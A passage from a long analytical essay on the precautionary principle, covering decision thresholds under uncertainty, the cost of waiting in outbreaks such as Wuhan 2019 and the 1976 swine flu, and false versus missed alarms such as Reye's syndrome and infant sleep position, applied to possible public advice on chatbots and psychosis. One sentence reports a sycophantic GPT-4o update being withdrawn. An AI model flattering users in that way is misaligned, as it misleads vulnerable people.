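Defenders reply that he has attacked a version that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply is convincing for a hazard like asbestos, but less so for emotional talk with chatbots, whose net effect on suicides is unknown. His objection has little force against advice to take breaks, though, because it is hard to think of a danger in taking a break that is comparable to psychosis.

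The philosopher Daniel Steel has a more systematic reply, outlined in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. Filling the blanks differently gives different versions of the principle, and an acceptable version must pass two tests. To be consistent, it must not also recommend against its own precaution. To be efficient, if it can consistently recommend either of two precautions, it must prefer the cheaper one.

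Suppose an agency adopts this version: "If a practice could plausibly lead to suicides, advise against it." The agency would have to advise against emotional talk with chatbots, but also against giving it up, since that could plausibly lead to suicides too. The version therefore fails the consistency test. The agency could demand stronger evidence than plausibility, which might rule out one of the two recommendations, or choose a different precaution, such as recommending breaks, that does not create the same danger.

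Steel's tests answer the objection that the principle must contradict itself, but the agency still has to weigh burdens against benefits. It has to choose how much safety to aim for, and if the target is ambitious, the benefits of even the least burdensome consistent way of reaching it may not justify the burden.

Sunstein is closer to his opponents than he appears, because he too would move from research to public disclosure to regulation as the evidence gets stronger.

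### Graded levels of proof

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* develops this idea into a scale. It sorts evidence into five levels and matches each with examples from law and everyday life. Two of the illustrative pieces of advice have thresholds that fall on the scale:

| Strength of evidence | Probability | Where this level is enough | Illustrative advice with a threshold here |
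|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1–10% | Insuring a house against fire | None |
| Weak | 10–33% | Precautions against a suspected chemical under Sweden's 1973 law | Avoid long sessions (20%) |
| Moderate | 33–65% | Much civil law | Take breaks (40%) |
| Strong | 65–90% | Trade restrictions to protect health under a main rule of the World Trade Organization | None |
| Very strong | 90–99% | Most criminal law | None |

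The scale is helpful because the proof needed depends on the purpose, which people often overlook when they argue that something is "unproven". A court may order someone to pay damages on evidence that would not justify sending them to prison. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill made a similar point about health in 1965, in a passage that the European Environment Agency quotes. He required stronger evidence for measures that were more burdensome to comply with. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

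An agency can also scale its response to the probability of harm. From 1984, a compensation scheme for workers at British Nuclear Fuels paid partial awards if the probability that radiation had caused a worker's illness was between 20% and 50%, and full awards above that. An agency could similarly advise only people with psychotic illness while the probability of harm is low, and advise more people if it rises.

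The scale's percentages need some caution because it lists statistical significance among its examples of very strong evidence. This may encourage the common mistake of thinking that a result significant at the 5% level has a 95% chance of being true. Such a result may still be more likely false than true if the suspected link was unlikely to begin with or the study was biased.

The number of reports doesn't determine the level of probability either. According to the European Environment Agency, four to seven cases were enough to prompt quick regulatory action on each of three substances, because the conditions involved, unlike psychosis, were so rare.

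### When every input is a guess

Because *p*, *G* and *K* are all guesses, dividing one by another gives a precise threshold that nobody should trust. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* goes further and denies that there is any credible way to reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure. The formula is more useful for finding out which guesses would change the decision.

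In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start with the probability *p* and calculate how much worse doing too little would have to be than doing too much to justify acting. The answer is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which doesn't require putting a number on either harm. For example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. To justify treating her, failing to treat would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They doubt that it is, so they recommend waiting.

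If the probability of harm is 20%, an agency has to judge only whether wrongly staying silent would be at least four times as bad as warning people needlessly. Nixon and colleagues suggest considering each type of consequence separately, starting with the most important. If the same decision is better on every one, the agency doesn't have to add them up.

Another approach is to use ranges and look for advice that does well across all of them. The ranges below are again illustrative, and the table includes a narrower piece of advice for people who are already ill:

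| Advice | *p* | *G* | *K* | Net result, least favourable inputs | Net result, most favourable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychotic or bipolar illness avoid long sessions | 30–80% | 800–4,000 | 100–600 | −360 | +3,100 |
| The same people avoid chatbots at night when they are sleeping badly | 30–80% | 400–2,000 | 20–100 | +20 | +1,580 |
| Everyone stops using chatbots for emotional talk | 5–50% | 10–200 | 50–1,000 | about −1,000 | +50 |
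| Everyone takes breaks, and stops if sleep suffers | 5–50% | 5–100 | 2–20 | about −20 | +48 |

Only the advice about nights does more good than harm in every case, so an agency could give it without settling the argument about probabilities. But requiring a net benefit in every case favours timid advice. With mid-range estimates, advice to avoid long sessions might do more good overall, and it would do more harm than good only if several estimates proved too favourable at once. The agency could start with the advice about nights and add the rest if better data support it.

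*G* should be the average harm averted if the link is real. If the advice might avert 500 or 3,500 months of illness, with equal chance, *G* is 2,000 months. An agency that has already lowered *G* because it doubts the link should not also multiply it by *p*, since that would count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of related double counting in medicine, where doctors use the same outcome both to define a disease and to measure the benefit of treating it.

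Some philosophers prefer rules that need no probabilities. Under the maximin rule, the agency chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome of silence is *G* and the worst outcome of advising is *K*, so the agency advises whenever *K* is smaller than *G*. Under the minimax regret rule, it chooses the option with the smallest possible regret, meaning how much worse that option could turn out than the alternative. Silence could turn out worse by *G* − *K* and advice by *K*, so the agency advises whenever *K* is less than half of *G*.

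These rules do not really avoid the problem. Maximin gives the same answer as the threshold formula with *p* set at 100%, and minimax regret gives the same answer with *p* at 50%. An agency using either would have to warn people about far-fetched harms if the burden of warning them was small enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit maximin to realistic threats and to cases where people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The second condition does not hold for the many users who care a great deal about what they gain from chatbots.

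People would disagree about values even if the data were perfect. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the threshold by a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. If a woman with bipolar disorder minds losing long conversations twice as much as the agency assumed, her threshold for the advice on long sessions is 40% instead of 20%. She might reasonably ignore advice that is right for most people with her illness.

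Psychiatrists know more than most people about the probability of harm, *p*, and about how much suffering a relapse causes, but they have no special authority on how much an evening of a chatbot's company is worth to someone who lives alone. The European Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political" and wants all interested parties involved as early as possible. For advice on chatbots, those parties would include patients who use them happily and families who blame them for a suicide.

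### Who is harmed and who bears the cost

Adding up months of healthy life treats each month as equally important, whoever loses it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to adding losses and gains together without regard to who receives them or whether those people chose the risk. In the illustrative advice on long sessions, 500 people avoid a relapse, while another 9,500, who also have a serious illness, give something up and get no benefit that year. The company whose product may be at fault gives up almost nothing, which is a reason to consider product changes before asking patients to change their habits.

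The threshold can also be much lower for a high-risk group than for the whole population. The advice on emotional talk had a *G* of 50 and a *K* of 400 for 100,000 people. Suppose that 1,000 of them have a high risk of psychosis and account for 40 of the 50 months of harm averted, but only 4 of the 400 in *K*. For this group the threshold is 10%. Weak evidence could therefore justify the advice for them, provided they could tell that it applied to them, even though the advice would be unjustified for the whole population if the link were certain.

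The agency could make the calculation fairer by giving extra weight to the people who would be worst off. If it counts the harm of psychosis double, the threshold for advice to take breaks falls from 40% to 20%. The advice on emotional talk remains unjustified unless the weight is more than eight. But some of the people who would suffer most from that advice are also badly off, such as those who are isolated and cannot get treatment. Giving them extra weight raises *K* and the threshold.

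A more radical objection is that some harms, such as death, are so grave that no number of small losses can outweigh them. On this view, if advice could prevent deaths and people would lose only some enjoyment by following it, the agency should give it even when the probability of preventing deaths is fairly low. This is a good argument for advising breaks if prolonged use can contribute to suicide. It does not settle whether to advise against emotional talk, because giving that up might also lead to deaths, and the agency would have to estimate which deaths are more likely.

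## What waiting costs: pandemic decisions

An agency that is unsure whether to warn the public can usually wait for more evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new evidence could change the decision and the benefit of a better decision would outweigh the harm that occurs in the meantime. A study too small to be conclusive fails the first condition, as does a large study if the advice would be justified whatever the result. The second condition is harder to meet when harm grows very fast, as it can in an epidemic.

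### The arithmetic of delay

The illustrative advice that people with psychotic or bipolar illness avoid long chatbot sessions would avert 2,000 months of illness over a year if long sessions are harmful, and would cost the equivalent of 400 months either way. Its action threshold was therefore 20%. Suppose the probability of harm is 30% and a study will settle the question in three months. These are the average net gains, in months of healthy life:

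| Option | First three months | Other nine months | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise for the whole year, whatever the study finds | +50 | +150 | +200 |
| Wait, and advise only if the study confirms the harm | 0 | +360 | +360 |
| Advise now, and withdraw the advice if the study finds no harm | +50 | +360 | +410 |

Waiting is better than committing to the whole year, because there is a 70% chance that the study will spare patients nine months of pointless effort. But advising now and staying ready to withdraw the advice is better than both. By advising, the agency gains 50 in the first three months, because the 30% probability is above the threshold. If the probability were 10%, advising would lose 50 in those months, and the agency should wait.

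So if the harm is steady and withdrawing the advice does no damage, the prospect of better evidence does not change the threshold for advising. But withdrawal usually does some damage. If a public retraction did as much damage as 100 months of illness, the 70% chance of having to make one would mean an expected loss equivalent to 70 months. That is more than the 50 months gained by advising early, so the agency should wait for the study.

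Contagion changes how much harm waiting can do. Suppose two hazards have each harmed 100 people so far. The first harms 25 more people every day, and the second is an infection whose total cases double every four days.

| Days of waiting | Extra cases, steady harm | Extra cases, doubling harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 200 | 300 |
| 20 | 500 | 3,100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 102,300 |

For the first four days, nobody could tell the steady harm from the infection by counting cases. Suppose a precaution would prevent all the extra cases, and keeping it up for 20 days is as bad as 250 cases. The steady harm would cause 500 cases in that time, so the precaution is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real is above 250/500, or 50%. This threshold stays at 50% for a 40-day wait if the burden of the precaution doubles too. For the infection, the threshold is about 8% for a 20-day wait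 and 0.5% for a 40-day one.

Real outbreaks do not double forever, and few precautions stop them completely. But if the precaution only lengthened the doubling time to eight days, it would still avert about 2,600 cases by day 20, and the probability threshold for acting would be below 10%. An official who acts on probabilities that low will usually raise a false alarm, even if every decision is correct.

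### A rule designed for incomplete evidence

Governments already have a rule for raising an alarm on this kind of evidence. The International Health Regulations, which cover 196 countries, oblige each government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that might become international emergencies. Officials assess an event with four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

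- Does the event have serious consequences for public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary for that place and time?
- Is it reasonably likely to spread to other countries?
- Is it reasonably likely to make countries restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza without going through the questions.

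None of the questions requires a known cause or a minimum number of cases. The guidance in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) includes events that pose a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases" have been identified. The amendments also direct officials to apply the test to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. They took effect in September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

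In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) measured how well the four questions work. An investigator applied them to 175 past events, using only information available at the time, and three experts judged afterwards which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not. The investigator could recognise famous outbreaks, so the count of 44 may be a little too high.

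Only about a third of the notifications would have been justified in retrospect. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable while notifications are few, because missing a real emergency would be much worse. A needless notification takes up some officials' time but requires nothing of the public. Public advice with the same error rate would be harder to defend, unless it required very little of people.

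### Wuhan, 31 December 2019

Early on 31 December 2019, Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) found online reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, China. It asked its Chinese counterpart about them and emailed WHO. The Chinese reply came that evening and included a public notice from Wuhan's health commission (Taiwan Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2019). The notice described 27 cases, mostly among merchants at a seafood market. Seven cases were severe. The commission had found no obvious spread between people and no infected medical staff.

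WHO learned of the cluster the same day. According to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), WHO's China office noticed the announcement on the commission's website, and its intelligence staff saw a media report on ProMED, an outbreak-monitoring service.

That day, Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the plane. In *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020), a statement from the following April, Taiwan CDC said officials had assumed the disease was spreading between people. By then Taiwan and WHO were arguing over whether the email had warned of this, so hindsight may have influenced the account. The text quoted by The Hindu said that patients were in isolation and asked for more information, but it did not mention spread between people. Taiwan CDC maintains that any public health professional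 would have inferred it from the mention of isolation.

The evidence for the inspections does not depend on anyone's memory. For a while the inspections seemed unnecessary. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare reported that after 26 flights carrying 2,845 passengers and crew, nine people had met the criteria for a suspected case and all nine had tested negative. On 22 January, Taiwan CDC announced that the inspections had identified the island's first imported case.

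China had confirmed person-to-person spread only two days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). A country that waited for that confirmation started 20 days after Taiwan. In the illustrative outbreak above, cases grow 32-fold in 20 days. Part of the delay was avoidable, since the Congressional Research Service also describes Chinese authorities trying to discipline people who shared information publicly. Terra Daily's *WHO, China could have acted faster on pandemic* reports that an independent panel set up by WHO later found "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly". *From security to solidarity* reports that the panel wanted governments to treat any outbreak of respiratory disease as a potential international emergency unless strong evidence suggests otherwise.

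Taiwan's decision was good given the evidence that day. Nobody knew the cause, Taiwan had been through SARS in 2003, and a lack of obvious spread among 27 patients is weak evidence that a disease cannot spread. The inspections burdened only the people on those flights, and Taiwan could stop them at any time. It is much harder to show that the inspections kept the epidemic out, because they would have missed infected passengers without symptoms.

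### Masks in early 2020

Wuhan's notice had also told residents to wear masks in public places, according to *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. But for the first months of 2020, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told healthy people that they did not need masks. On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged Americans to stop buying them. He argued that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them.

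The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. WHO waited until 5 June to recommend that governments encourage masks where the virus was widespread and people could not keep their distance.

In March, officials had only a few trials of mask-wearing outside hospitals, mostly on influenza, and the results were mixed. They also worried that people would handle masks badly or take more risks while wearing them. Hospitals were running short of surgical masks, which was a good reason to ask the public to leave them for hospital staff. But the shortage was not evidence that masks don't work, and it did not apply to cloth masks.

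Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and her colleagues argued in the *BMJ* on 9 April that governments should not wait for better trials of masks, because covid was a serious threat, masks were cheap, and even limited protection could save lives. This precautionary argument is stronger for an infection than for most other hazards, because small effects compound. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and masks reduce that to 2.3. The reduction is only 8%, but by the tenth round of infection there are fewer than half as many new cases.

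Critics, including the sociologist Robert Dingwall, replied that asking a whole population to cover its face is an intervention with unknown effects. They thought it could give false reassurance and make life harder for some people, such as those who lip-read, so precaution was a reason to hold back. This resembles Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle can support either acting or not acting. The critics were right to consider these harms, but they would mostly have stayed about the same from week to week while infections were multiplying, and governments could have dropped the advice if the harms had proved serious.

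A better objection is that there is no benefit to accumulate if masks have no effect. Later trials suggest they have a small one. In a Danish trial published in November 2020, 1.8% of people advised to wear surgical masks became infected, against 2.1% of the others, which left it unclear whether the advice protected them. A much larger trial in Bangladesh found that promoting masks reduced symptomatic infections by about a tenth. Neither result existed in April 2020, so neither can show whether Greenhalgh or her critics reasoned better at the time.

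### Swine flu, 1976

The US swine flu programme is the best-known case of acting too soon. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed its history for the next health secretary in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*.

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC found swine flu in four cases, including his. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Further tests brought the number of sick men to 13 and suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two of the officials responsible for the programme, puts the number infected at more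 than 200. Investigators found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there recalled that Alexander got no answer.

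The estimates became more alarming as officials passed them up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" in a memo. Two days after he finished it, the health secretary told the budget director that, on current projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford announced on 24 March that the government would vaccinate the whole population.

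In his memo, Sencer treated making the vaccine and giving it to 213 million people as one decision, due within two weeks. Only the manufacturing was that urgent, because vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Vaccination could not begin for months, and it started on 1 October. The government could have spent that time learning more with almost no downside, because nobody could have been vaccinated sooner.

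Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild, and no new outbreak appeared. This evidence was useful, but the government had never decided what evidence would make it hold the vaccine back.

Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop after an injection, but flu makes people ill within days, and air travel could spread it across the country before clinics were ready. If cases doubled every four days, there would be about 11 times as many after two weeks. A plan to stockpile therefore had to start vaccinating at a very early sign, such as a second outbreak anywhere.

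On 11 October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after vaccination at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. Its staff had expected such deaths, but officials had not warned the public, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

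The next reports were harder to dismiss. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Denton Peterson, a state immunisation officer, phoned the CDC, but a surveillance doctor there showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature, found earlier reports, and learned of three more cases within a week. Alabama then reported three cases and New Jersey one. The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states, and the first results suggested a higher risk among vaccinated people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. Moving from one anecdote to a comparison group and a decision took about four weeks, which was fast.

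By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, though it notes that later research was inconsistent. That rate would mean roughly 400 to 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put deaths at about one per two million people vaccinated.

These risks were small compared with those of even a mild pandemic. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccination had halved the risk of death in a similar pandemic, it would have lowered each vaccinated person's chance of dying by about 1 in 13,000. Counting only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.7%. In March, the advisers had privately put the chance higher than that. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefit would have far outweighed the risk if swine flu had been spreading, and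 they are probably right. But it was not spreading, and the calculation leaves out survivors with paralysis, more than 4,000 lawsuits and the damage to the CDC's reputation. It also compares vaccination with doing nothing, although the government could have stored the finished vaccine.

Verdicts on the programme still differ. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a false alarm but don't think the decision was obviously wrong, even in hindsight. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the National Academies book, Neustadt and Fineberg approve of making the vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus but think it was a mistake to inject people without more concrete evidence. Their position fits the arithmetic better, because making the vaccine preserved the option of acting quickly and using it could wait.

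Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and giving it to the whole population should have been separate decisions, each with its own deadline and stated assumptions. Sencer's plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough, that manufacturers would not need protection from lawsuits, and that everyone could be vaccinated in three months. The first two failed before the programme began. Officials did review the plan in June and July, but without a list of assumptions they had little to check. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend settling in advance which evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be. They suggest an automatic trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

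### Judging decisions by what was knowable

Taiwan's officials and Sencer both acted on a small cluster of cases in one place. The officials look wise and Sencer looks reckless partly because of how the two outbreaks turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending he had told them was true.

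The bias may affect the evidence about 1976. The advisers told Neustadt and Fineberg their odds, which ranged from 2% to 20%, after the pandemic had failed to appear, and they may have been more worried on 10 March. An agency can avoid this problem by recording its probabilities and reasons on the day it decides. Many of the scientists involved in 1976 disliked giving probabilities because they considered them unscientific.

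If the pneumonia in Wuhan had died out, Taiwan would have wasted a few weeks of inspectors' time. If swine flu had returned, Sencer's plan to vaccinate early would probably have saved more lives than a stockpile, because more people would already have been immune. So Taiwan's decision was sound whichever way the outbreak went, but vaccinating early was worthwhile only if the pandemic came.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

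As far as anyone knows, psychosis linked to chatbots doesn't pass from one patient to the next, so the case for acting on very low probabilities doesn't apply here. The number of users is growing, but far more slowly than an epidemic. ChatGPT went from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling about every 13 months. If the harm per user stayed the same, the total rate of harm would be about 17% higher after a three-month wait. The steady-harm calculation is therefore close enough for most advice about chatbots and mental health. Voice-cloning fraud may be more like an infection, because criminals can copy a method that works.

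A model update can increase harm much more suddenly than a new virus can. At Fort Dix and in Wuhan, officials saw a few local cases while nearly everyone else was still unexposed. A company can change its chatbot for all its users within a day or two, so there may be no small group of early cases as a warning. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would help. For a chatbot with 500 million users, that is five million people, enough to reveal some rare harms, and the other 99% would provide a comparison group.

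Companies can also withdraw a new version, which is impossible with a virus. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. A health agency could hardly have drafted advice in that time, let alone reached 500 million people. If only one version has the fault, an expert who sees the first reports should probably contact the company before addressing the public. Public advice is more useful if the company disputes the problem, if all chatbots share it, or if people are running a downloaded model that nobody can recall. Restoring an old version also doesn't help people who are already deluded.

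Frequent model updates also make waiting less attractive. The study in the first example was going to answer the question in three months. If the company replaces the model after two, the result will apply to a product few people still use. Whoever has already given advice should also review it after a major update.

An agency could set its other triggers as Neustadt and Fineberg recommend. It might draft advice for people with psychotic illness now, and issue it if two hospitals independently find several patients who became worse while using the same model. It might extend the advice to everyone only if a controlled study found new psychosis in people with no history of it, and withdraw the advice if a study large enough to detect a meaningful effect found none. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them before the next alarming case makes the news.

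## How often warnings are wrong, and what the errors cost

In a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as over-regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms and concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

### Four false alarms out of 88

A case had to meet two conditions. First, a regulator suspected a risk and acted on it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Most cases failed one condition or the other:

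| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk is real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was the 1976 swine flu programme. Another came in 1977, when the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to matter in people. US regulators also held back food irradiation, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for expected losses from a crop disease that turned out to be mild that year.

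The four false alarms are 4.5% of the 88 cases reviewed, not of all warnings. The 88 are cases that somebody complained about, and nobody knows how many warnings drew no complaint. If later evidence cleared half of the 32 unresolved cases, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the original version of the review labelled many highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

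Hansen and Tickner also maintain that false alarms are rare compared with missed alarms, but the two collections cannot show which error is more common because the agency's earlier volume consisted entirely of missed alarms. False alarms are also not always corrected as quickly as Hansen and Tickner suggest they may be, since the saccharin label stayed until 2000. Their review does refute the claim that most famous scares were baseless, but this is a more modest conclusion than the one they draw.

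The larger problem for public advice is that the definition covers only alarms that led to regulation. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a report in *The Lancet* on 12 children. Parents or doctors recalled signs of autism appearing soon after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner count the episode as an unregulated alarm. But many parents refused the vaccine. In England, coverage among two-year-olds fell from 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles outbreaks followed.

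Advice about chatbots would have no legal force either, so it would fall outside the definition no matter how wrong it was. The 4.5% figure is therefore not evidence that such advice is rarely wrong.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, usually in a child who has just had flu or chickenpox. It killed 31% of the American patients whose outcome doctors reported between December 1980 and 1997. *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (1982) describes interviews that investigators in Michigan held in spring 1980 with the parents of 25 children who had developed it the previous winter. During the earlier infection, 24 of the 25 had taken aspirin, but so had 34 of 46 similar children who did not develop the syndrome. The first figure alone would have made the link look stronger than it was, but the odds of having taken aspirin were still about 8.5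 times as high among the children with Reye's. In a larger set of CDC figures, 95 of 98 patients had taken aspirin, against 114 of 160 others, which gives an odds ratio of about 13.

*Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) gives the dates of the main official warnings. The Los Angeles Times (1987) and the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2016) describe the resistance. The Center was defending an official whom critics blamed for the delay.

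| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | The CDC begins to caution doctors and parents |
| March 1982 | Schering-Plough, an aspirin maker, tells thousands of paediatricians to "feel confident" in recommending it |
| June 1982 | The surgeon general advises against aspirin for children with flu or chickenpox |
| September 1982 | The health secretary proposes a compulsory warning label |
| November 1982 | The American Academy of Pediatrics asks for a delay until there is "more conclusive evidence", and the secretary withdraws the proposal |
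| 1986 | The United States requires the label, and Britain issues its own warning |

Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned for the label, counted more than 610 cases and 175 deaths from the beginning of 1982 and called them preventable. That probably overstates the harm from the delay, because a label would not have reached or persuaded every parent. Belay and colleagues reported just under 100 cases a year in 1985 and 1986, and at most 36 a year from 1987. If the label accounts for that drop of about 64 cases a year, the delay led to about 20 deaths a year, or roughly 70 between the withdrawal of the proposal and 1986.

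Some researchers still doubt that aspirin was to blame. *Is aspirin a cause of Reye's syndrome?* points out that cases were falling well before the warning label. But official warnings and news coverage began in 1980, so an early fall would be expected if the warnings worked. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of professional and media warnings about the association between aspirin use*, credit the media with a central role in changing how parents used aspirin. Part of the fall may have been chance, because 1980 was a peak year, with 555 cases, and the number varied with the type of flu in circulation. The sceptical paper also claims that nobody had demonstrated salicylates, the group of drugs that includes aspirin, in patients' blood or urine, but Belay and colleagues report them in the blood of 435 of the 531 patients with test results.

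The academy's request for conclusive evidence was a mistake even given what doctors knew in 1982. Parents could give paracetamol for a fever instead, so children lost almost nothing by avoiding aspirin. When following a warning is that small a burden, even a small chance that the harm is real justifies issuing it.

### Babies who slept on their fronts

Advice about babies' sleep led to far more deaths. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. In a 1944 study, 68% of the babies who died had been on their fronts, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). Most babies at the time slept in other positions. New York State briefly campaigned against front sleeping, until a paediatrician argued that babies could breathe through blankets and that blaming suffocation made parents feel guilty.

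Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) reviewed 83 childcare texts and 40 studies in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of his best-selling manual, but on their fronts in 1956. He later explained that a baby who vomits while lying on its back is more likely to choke. Many other books recommended front sleeping until 1988.

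By 1970, two studies together showed that the odds of SIDS were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs. No further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986. Britain began its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991, and SIDS deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries after similar campaigns.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the harmful advice led to 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991. They assumed that without it, the British rate would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign. They attribute at least 50,000 more deaths to the same advice in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the British figure crude, and it is based on the assumption that sleeping position explains the whole fall in deaths. The 1970 evidence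 was also thin, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 7.47, and one of the two research teams doubted its own result. Someone who thinks 1970 is too early might start from 1986, when the comparison of front sleeping with all other positions also became statistically significant. At the average rate of excess deaths, a campaign at the start of 1987 would still have saved about 3,000 babies in England and Wales.

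This missed alarm began with a false alarm. Spock advised putting babies to sleep on their fronts so they wouldn't choke, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale vomit more often. His advice is not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, yet it may have killed more people than all four of their false alarms combined. It seemed to have little downside because turning a baby over cost parents nothing, but nobody had checked whether the new position was safe.

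The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk anyway, so while experts favoured front sleeping, many of the babies who slept on their fronts came from lower-risk families. Front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death in studies from before the advice changed, and multiplied them by almost seven in studies from afterwards. Wrong advice about chatbots could look harmless for the same reason, if most of the people who followed it were already at low risk.

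### The pill letter of 1995

A warning can be right about a hazard and still do harm. On 18 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines wrote to doctors about "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained newer hormones. Studies had found that these pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills.

The absolute risks were small:

| Group | Clots per 100,000 women a year (approximate) |
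|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not on the pill | 5 |
| Older pills | 15 |
| Third-generation pills | 30 |
| Pregnant | 60 |

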